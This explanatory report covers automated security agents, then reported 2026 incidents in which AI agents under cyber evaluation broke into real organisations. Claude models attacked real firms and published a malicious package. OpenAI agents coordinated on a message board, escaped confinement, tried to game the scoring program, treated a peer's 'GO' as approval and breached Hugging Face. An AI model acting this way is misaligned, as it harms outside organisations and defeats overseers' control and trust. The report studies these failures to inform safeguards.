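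Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Someone had to fix each one in person, which took many organisations hours or days. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to detect disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. They classified 239 of the 1,098 affected services as directly concerned with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. About 58% of the services whose recovery they timed were back within six hours, but 8% were down for more than 48. The internet scans show only that the disruptions coincided with the outage, and some services may have kept working inside the hospital.

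The insurer Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Health-care companies lost the most, at $1.9 billion, while six airlines lost about $860 million. Dividing $5.4 billion by all 8.5 million machines gives $635 each. The true average is higher, because many of those machines belonged to smaller companies and public bodies, whose losses the estimate leaves out. Even $635 is far above the $200 assumed for the laptop, because these machines failed together and disrupted check-in desks and hospital wards.

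An AI agent could cause similar damage if all its copies received the same false warning about a common program. Isolation would be easier to undo than a crash, as long as the software on the isolated machine could still receive the command to reconnect.

### Staging, undoing and capping

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it sent descriptions of new threats to everyone at once so that they would arrive quickly. After the outage, it began sending these in stages too, starting with a small test group and waiting after each stage to check for problems. Customers can also choose when they receive updates.

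Staging an update delays protection for most customers. Suppose CrowdStrike sends an update to 1% of 8.5 million machines immediately, to 10% after two hours and to the rest after four. If it notices a fault within the first two hours, 85,000 machines crash instead of 8.5 million. If one update in a thousand is as bad as the one in 2024, staging saves about $5.3 million per update on average, using Parametrix's estimate. Suppose also that attackers break into one unprotected machine in a million each hour, at a cost of $100,000 each. The delay then costs about $3.2 million per update. Staging is the better choice under these assumptions, but if attacks were twice as frequent, it would be cheaper to send the update to everyone at once. Urgent updates should therefore be delayed less than routine ones. The July 2024 update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying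 it would have done little harm.

Reversible actions lower the cost of a mistake. If the hospital's server reconnects automatically after half an hour unless an analyst intervenes, a wrong isolation costs about $8,700 instead of $70,000, and the threshold falls from 26% to 4%. But if the server was compromised and nobody has checked it by then, it reconnects with the intruder still on it. Some harm also outlasts the isolation, such as when a test result reaches a doctor too late.

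Administrators need a way to reverse an automated action that the action itself cannot disable. Microsoft keeps an isolated machine connected to its security services and says staff can release it from a web page. Administrators cannot use that page if the software has disabled their accounts. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, told CSO Online that if customers leave such tools unconfigured, attackers could use them to disable administrators' accounts and slow the response.

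A cap limits how many machines an agent may isolate before a person has to approve more. With a cap of 20, a false warning about a common program cuts off 20 machines instead of 5,000. But the cap can also let a real attack spread. If 20 other machines are infected when the agent reaches its cap, and the infection doubles every five minutes, more than a thousand will be infected after 29 minutes, about the median response time of the human reviewers in Canale's simulation. A separate cap for each department or kind of machine would let the agent keep isolating some machines after it reaches one cap.

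Organisations can also exempt their most important machines from automatic action. A Microsoft manager explains in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* that wrongly isolating machines significantly disrupts operations, so the company exempted key systems. This stops the agent from cutting off a hospital's servers by mistake, but it doesn't protect them from an intruder who reaches them.

*SecODD* (2026) proposes making an agent's authority depend on what it knows. In its example, an agent sees software renaming masses of files on an important server, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of a migration that staff had approved, and the isolation cuts off service to customers. Under the proposal, an agent without access to the calendar of planned changes may only advise. An agent also needs two independent signs of ransomware before it acts, and it loses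 its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of machine. Waiting for the second sign delays the response, but the other two conditions add no delay while the agent is behaving well.

### Whether the agent should need approval

The case for acting without approval rests on speed and staffing. The consultant Robert Enderle told CSO Online that automated attacks have made human response times "effectively obsolete", since the attacker is established before an analyst sees the alarm. Microsoft cites a figure that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated for lack of capacity. Both arguments favour Microsoft's product, but the problem is real, and an approval step is useless if no one is there to approve. *PocketAgents* (2026) also describes attackers moving faster than people can sort alarms, but presents deciding when to act as the hard part.

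Enriquez wants safeguards for powerful accounts and limits that account for the whole system. According to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), security chiefs ask what harm false positives will do, whether the organisation can rehearse and undo an action, whether records are adequate, and when a person must step in. Some defenders also doubt that speed matters so much, since ordinary precautions stop many fast attacks.

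Most people in this dispute want approval to be required for some actions but not all. Ullrich thinks automatic isolation is most useful where security teams are short of staff, and Microsoft recommends excluding some machines from it. The evidence supports letting software isolate single workstations for a limited time, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. The evidence for automatic action on shared servers and administrators' accounts is much weaker. Canale would similarly restrict automatic action to cases where confidence is high and little can go wrong.

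Whether the agent should isolate a server without approval also depends on the time of day. In the hospital example, an analyst could investigate within half an hour. If the alarm comes at night and nobody will see it for eight hours, the intruder's chance of bringing down the hospital rises from 2% to 28%. A wrong isolation would also last eight hours and cost twice as much, but the threshold still falls from 26% to about 5%. A hospital that sensibly requires approval during the day may therefore have good reason to let the agent act alone at night, or to pay an analyst to work overnight.

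## Claude's attacks on real organisations during tests

When AI companies test how well their models can carry out cyberattacks, they rely on confinement, the barriers that keep the agent being tested away from real systems. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had lacked these barriers, and that Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems in four incidents.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into an invented organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines online. The instructions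 also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Claude ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the model could do.

Anthropic began searching its test records on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It found three incidents within a day and notified the victims on July 27. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the incidents.

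### A real company with the invented company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of an invented company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the website of a real company with a nearly identical name.

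The model noticed that the website was real and attacked it anyway. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. Three other runs of the same test attacked the same company.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a longer study published in September, tried to find out what the model had been thinking. The researchers inserted questions at various points in the record of the run and let the model answer. It said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had authorisation to access the system. It thought the most likely explanation was an arrangement between the company and the organisers. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

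The model could therefore work out the right answer when asked, but it rarely considered the question unprompted. When the researchers replayed key moments of the attack, its reasoning included questions about ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of the replays.

The researchers also changed what Opus 4.7 saw just before it acted. In unaltered replays, the model accessed or attacked the real company's system 69% of the time. Evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, nearly all of it read-only. A firm prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's misidentification was mainly a mistake about permission, and a statement of scope might well have prevented it.

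### The package that 15 outside systems ran

Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a different invented company when it found setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist. Claude decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's computers to install it. Claude used PyPI, the real public registry that supplies most Python software.

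Early on, Claude reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was in fact the correct year. It spent most of the session trying to open an account, and once looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

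The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked its login details, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database. Claude thought the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

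Claude had not chosen this victim and did not know the company existed. Once the package was public, anyone who installed it became a target, so the harm depended on who installed it.

### The model that recognised a real target and stopped

The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had finished. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether it was real. It found genuine security certificates but some replies seemed implausibly fast, and it concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

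Claude then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and mistook machines near its original target for those of other contestants. It tried to break into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a means of controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and ended the attack.

In July Anthropic described this as the behaviour it most wanted to see, and suggested cautiously that more advanced models might respond better. But when researchers in the September study replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions for the model to have an even chance of having stopped. If a model that continues once tends to continue again,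 it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

The model stopped much more readily when the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay with that option, it ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### The incident from January 2026

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task because it had become impossible. The abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

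Between those attempts it kept looking for the flag. It found an outsider's machine, gained administrator access, collected more login details, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its budget. The model never questioned in its recorded reasoning whether it had authorisation, and it considered that the machines might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of that reasoning.

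Anthropic is less worried by this incident than by the other three, largely because the model tried to stop, although this did not help the owner of the machine. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August, about seven months after it happened, because its first search had missed a set of records.

### Errors of set-up and errors of judgement

In all four incidents, people had left the internet connection open, had not stated the scope and were not watching the runs live. Something in each incident also made the exercise harder to finish or easier to confuse with the outside world.

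| Model | What else was wrong with the set-up | What the model got wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The invented company had a real company's name | Assumed that a target it could reach was in scope | User data copied, records changed, an account deleted |
| Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a package name that anyone could register | Explained away signs that the registry was real | 15 systems ran malicious code, and Claude entered one company's database |
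| Research model | The target shut down before the task was finished | Took strangers' machines for other contestants' targets | One system entered and files copied |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The command to abort failed | Did not ask whether it had permission | One system entered and personal data read |

The incidents resulted from both faulty confinement and bad judgement by the models. Working confinement would have kept the same bad judgement from harming anyone, and a model that stopped at the first sign of a real company would have done little damage even with the open connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction about the confinement, because the models did not escape from anything.

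In July Anthropic put most of the blame on the test set-up. It argued that models told they had no internet access could "arguably reasonably" mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

A separate set of tests supports the revision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had deliberately given agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 of the 122. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented people to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused,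 and AISI found no resulting harm. An accidental connection therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But AISI had also made mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs its instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope.

### What Anthropic means by biased reasoning and recklessness

In its September study, Anthropic identified two faults in the models' judgement. Biased reasoning, or motivated reasoning in psychology, is interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness is willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Neither fault implies that Claude wanted to hurt anyone. Anthropic found no goal beyond winning the exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

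To test for bias, the researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had seen during its run to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding events. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was debating whether the systems were real.

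The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias in Mythos 5, because the researchers asked the copies the question directly, while nobody asked the model during the attack. The model's reasoning ignored the question in 27% of its actions. But inattention doesn't explain the 72% in which it described the evidence as part of a simulation.

The evidence of recklessness comes from replays of the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. As signs that the internet was real grew stronger, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility rose from 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Mythos 5 gave up the real registry in every replay only when it received an explicit message that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated registry instead.

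When asked how likely it was that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 2% or less. Even a 5% chance should have been enough to stop it, because stopping would at worst have meant failing an exercise.

Reminders of the scope also quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A list of permitted systems at the start of the instructions may therefore have little effect by the end of a run of nearly 2,000 actions.

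AISI's researchers reached similar conclusions in simulated copies of their own test, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

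### What 43 in a million measures

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them had led to break-ins. The rate is

6 / 141,006 = 0.0000426,

or about 4.3 per 100,000 runs, 43 per million, or one in 23,500. It is a fair description of those runs, but a poor forecast for any others.

Four of the six runs came from the same test and hit the same company. Their errors were correlated because each run began with the same unlucky name and open connection. Counting incidents instead of runs halves the rate to 2.1 per 100,000. Three incidents are too few for a precise estimate. If they occurred independently, a standard 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000.

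The rate also depends on how many runs had a faulty set-up, which Anthropic has not published. Suppose only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had both an open connection and a target that the agent couldn't reach or break into. If all six break-ins came from those runs, the rate under those conditions was 0.6%, about 140 times the published one. With working confinement, the rate would have been zero. AISI's agents, which had open access and a hard task, went out of scope in 8% of all runs, and Mythos 5 did so in 21% of its runs. AISI also counted failed attempts, so its figures are not strictly comparable either.

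The count was also incomplete, because the first search missed records that included the January incident. Adding that incident raises the number of runs from six to seven. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, but only because Anthropic had added records in which an attack was unlikely.

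When Claude reviews another model's actions, that model's reasoning can mislead it. Anthropic tested a monitor, also based on Claude, that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. It would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. When given only the actions, it flagged about half. The wider search did find that incident again, but a model's reasoning could have misled it in other cases.

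### Meta's disclosure and other tests by Irregular

On August 5, 2026, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems during a security test. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. Mann's article in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, broke the story. It identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a source who said that the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta's statement said the breach was similar to those at other companies but did not give the number of runs, which would be needed to calculate a rate.

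OpenAI and Google had similar trouble with tests that Irregular ran. *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which the model attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

Models from four developers attacked real organisations in tests run by a single company. Using models from different developers does not protect against errors that come from a shared test environment.

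Google knew about its cases in July but disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said they did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm. Other developers may have made the same choice, so there may be more incidents than those published.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review. It has since introduced monitors that halt a run when a model tests the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside partners must meet new requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The tests before each release now include a faulty exercise with no solution inside its scope, a situation Anthropic had never tested before.

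Anthropic also admitted a mistake in training. It had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of them trained on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the other version because staff found it much more usable and there was little evidence at the time that the extra training helped. Anthropic now thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the released model averages 4.1, while a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averages 2.8.

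Newer models did better in a simulated exercise that could be won only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Another AI model ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, and in this case they were right. Anthropic therefore can't tell how much of the 31 to 33% would carry over to real targets.

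Most of what is known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which described its models' behaviour more favourably in its first account than in its second. The company has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an outside investigation. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic was also giving METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own employees.

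## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face together during a security test, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work separately. Claude's mistaken attacks, by contrast, came from agents working alone.

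OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside assessment for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Both models lacked the safeguards in customers' versions because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities.

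### From an unreachable file to a public disclosure

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to get the files and tried unsuccessfully to gain internet access. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. The agents later got out of their test environment.

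| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | One agent tried to get around an impossible task | No reported response |
| May 12–13 | Agents began leaving each other notes | No reported response |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents took control of the shared service | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that stopping the test was not required |
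| July 4–7 | The agents' heavy use crashed the service | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 8–10 | Agents reached the internet again and shared leaked Hugging Face logins | No reported response |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and shut them out |
| July 16 | Agents were still running at OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
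| July 19–20 | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it with the breach |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its part |

OpenAI learned almost by accident that its agents were responsible. It had found logins for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with an intruder.

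### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is told about a known weakness in a program and must turn it into a working attack. It proves success by submitting a flag. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and attacked the company to get it.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents wanted to learn how the scoring program worked and how to fool it, rather than to find the answers. Within hours of setting up a new message board on July 8, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to learn about the program from records of other runs stored at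 Hugging Face.

OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on July 8 and received full marks. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the attack did nothing for their scores. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore resulted from a mistaken belief about OpenAI's test software.

The agents went further into the network because of a second bad guess. An agent that coordinated much of the work thought Hugging Face's computers might also be running the programs that the agents were supposed to attack. It considered this unlikely but assigned other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and the coordinator seems to have dropped the idea.

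The agents generally knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task, so this was not target misidentification. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then went back to its goal. OpenAI's agents more often acknowledged the problem and carried on, whereas Claude had usually convinced itself that its targets were simulated or permitted.

### What the agents reached

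The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that run its live service. They went from one compromised component to administrative control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also took four private code repositories and logins for systems including the company's internal messaging.

Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day. On July 11, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. About a fifth of the total dates from July 9, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers, so the log also covers their preparations.

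Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets. It still had to rebuild machines, replace logins, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. The agents also harmed people with even less connection to the test. They took over a customer's program on the cloud service Modal, and stored stolen logins in an account belonging to another company's customer. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data into a public dataset.

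Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the investigation, a false positive caused by the many real attack commands in the log. OpenAI had turned off the corresponding safeguards on the attacking agents. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

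### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be attacked through the intended weakness. That would be 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved, so models may have obtained flags for some of these tasks in other ways, which OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. If so, the test was already rewarding shortcuts before the agents found Hugging Face.

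Training had also rewarded agents for getting around the limits of a task. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this sort of tampering became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

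An agent that correctly reported that a task was impossible would have scored no better than one that failed, so even a small chance of cheating successfully made it worthwhile to keep trying. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In Anthropic's tests, broader training of this kind reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

### More time to go wrong

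OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning to use on a task, in some cases far more than customers can buy. Agents given more reasoning were more likely to test the limits of their environment and join the message board. OpenAI set these amounts itself, so the pattern probably isn't just a result of hard tasks taking longer.

Part of the effect comes simply from the length of the runs. At a constant 1% chance of leaving its scope in any hour, an agent would do so in 38% of two-day runs and 62% of four-day runs. Many of the agents ran for several days. OpenAI also found that agents turned to riskier methods as they worked, so the hourly chance itself rose. An agent probably tries the permitted approaches first and has only unpermitted ones left after those fail.

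Adaptability is less clearly an advantage when a task has no permitted solution. An agent that tries something else after each failed step will exhaust the permitted methods and then try ones that aren't permitted. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent because long, difficult work requires it. Limiting the model's running time would have reduced the risk, but would also have prevented OpenAI from measuring what it could do with more time.

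### How one discovery produced hundreds of attackers

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Fifty-three agents posted on the board within three hours of its first message.

Early on July 11, one agent found a way to get data from a Hugging Face server, and another confirmed it and posted instructions. At that point, about a fifth of the agents on the board were part of the effort against Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours and found that over 90% of them soon joined in.

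Communication made the agents' errors arrive together, and it also increased the expected number of attackers, because one agent's discovery raised every other agent's chance of attacking. Suppose each of 533 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into a company, which gives a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents keep their discoveries to themselves, an average of about 0.5 agents get in. If they share them, and 90% of the agents attack whenever one finds a way in, the average number of attackers is about 200.

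False beliefs spread among the agents as easily as useful discoveries. Agents told newcomers that the scoring program would check their methods and warned that looking at a flag would supposedly disqualify them. An agent working alone might have made the same mistake after reading the ExploitGym paper, but would have been less likely to spend days acting on it. One agent on the board sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

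A group can also run risky experiments that would be foolish for a lone agent, which has only one task to lose. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. Others recruited agents that had little time left, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them.

In one exchange on the message board, an agent's post took the place of human approval. One agent stopped before running commands on Hugging Face's servers because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no more right to approve the attack than it did. Requiring approval doesn't prevent this kind of mistake unless agents check who is giving it.

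One agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data, but their objections had little effect on the rest. The group was also disorganised at times, with agents duplicating work, blocking each other's access and ignoring requests to pause.

### The alert of June 27

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on before the agents reached Hugging Face. An internal team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May. The clearest chance to stop the agents came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scans to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. They still advised that stopping the test wasn't required.

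The detector worked and the staff correctly identified the source, but they responded wrongly. OpenAI hasn't explained their reasoning. Under the rule for isolating a suspicious machine, pausing the test would probably have been worthwhile even if a break-in was unlikely. If a needless pause would have cost $100,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a break-in at another company would have cost $10 million, pausing was worthwhile at any chance of a break-in above 1%. Both figures are hypothetical, but a paused test inconveniences only a few researchers.

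Eight days later, after the agents had crashed the shared service, OpenAI found they had gained administrative control of it. The company blocked the route they had used, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, although the on-call staff had found it in June. The repair did little to stop agents that could look for other weaknesses. The earliest agents that Wijk and colleagues could trace in the new tests started at about 21:00 UTC, and agents were on the internet again about three hours later.

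The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers two weeks after the June alert. They gained administrative control less than 13 hours later, and more than a week passed before OpenAI's next alert. In the five and a half hours between that alert and the first steps to stop the test, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys belonging to OpenAI.

Hugging Face responded faster, although the attack began on a Saturday. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion by connecting several faint signals, and the company shut the agents out on July 13. It has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

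Something other than human intervention may have slowed the attack most. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers think an unrelated process probably ended these runs, but they don't know which. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

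OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof for its most severe alerts, so staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, this rule would have paused the agents about two hours before they read the stored passwords. Researchers lose time under the rule whenever an alert is false. The company is also working on tools that stop a test if nobody responds to an alert.

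### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have helped

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models working on ExploitGym attack systems outside their scope. The company compared the sparse instructions it uses in research with the instructions and software that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the customer version could reduce such attacks to less than 1% of the baseline rate.

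The figure is relative, and OpenAI has not published the baseline. If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. Those seven might still have found a way in and told the others through a message board, though the others would have been less willing to follow.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had restricted access to that model, and Wijk and colleagues were told that even its own researchers could not use it, so the experiments presumably relied on other models. The company says attacks "can drop" by this much, which suggests the reduction varied. Instructions may also become less effective over a run of several days, as reminders of the scope did with Mythos 5.

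OpenAI also reports that a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. It says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so the system might do worse on unfamiliar behaviour.

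### What the outside investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. To check for gaps, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

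OpenAI chose the period to be investigated and agreed on the questions with the investigators. They did not examine its safeguards, its handling of the incident or the training that produced the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, although they state that they disclosed any important removals. Their only payment was about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

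The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, a reviewing agent suggested that the change might be less worrying because the other attackers had approved it.

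The records are not entirely trustworthy, because about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scoring program. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The broad findings, such as the number of messages and the rush to join the attack, depend little on any single record, but the agents' motives are less certain.

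### Public statistics and government websites

OpenAI described the breach as an outlier caused by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but later discoveries make it look less unusual. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* adds that the activity occurred during training and testing, and that four of the organisations were Australian government bodies. The number may rise because OpenAI was still reviewing some 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Many of the notified organisations may have suffered no break-in.

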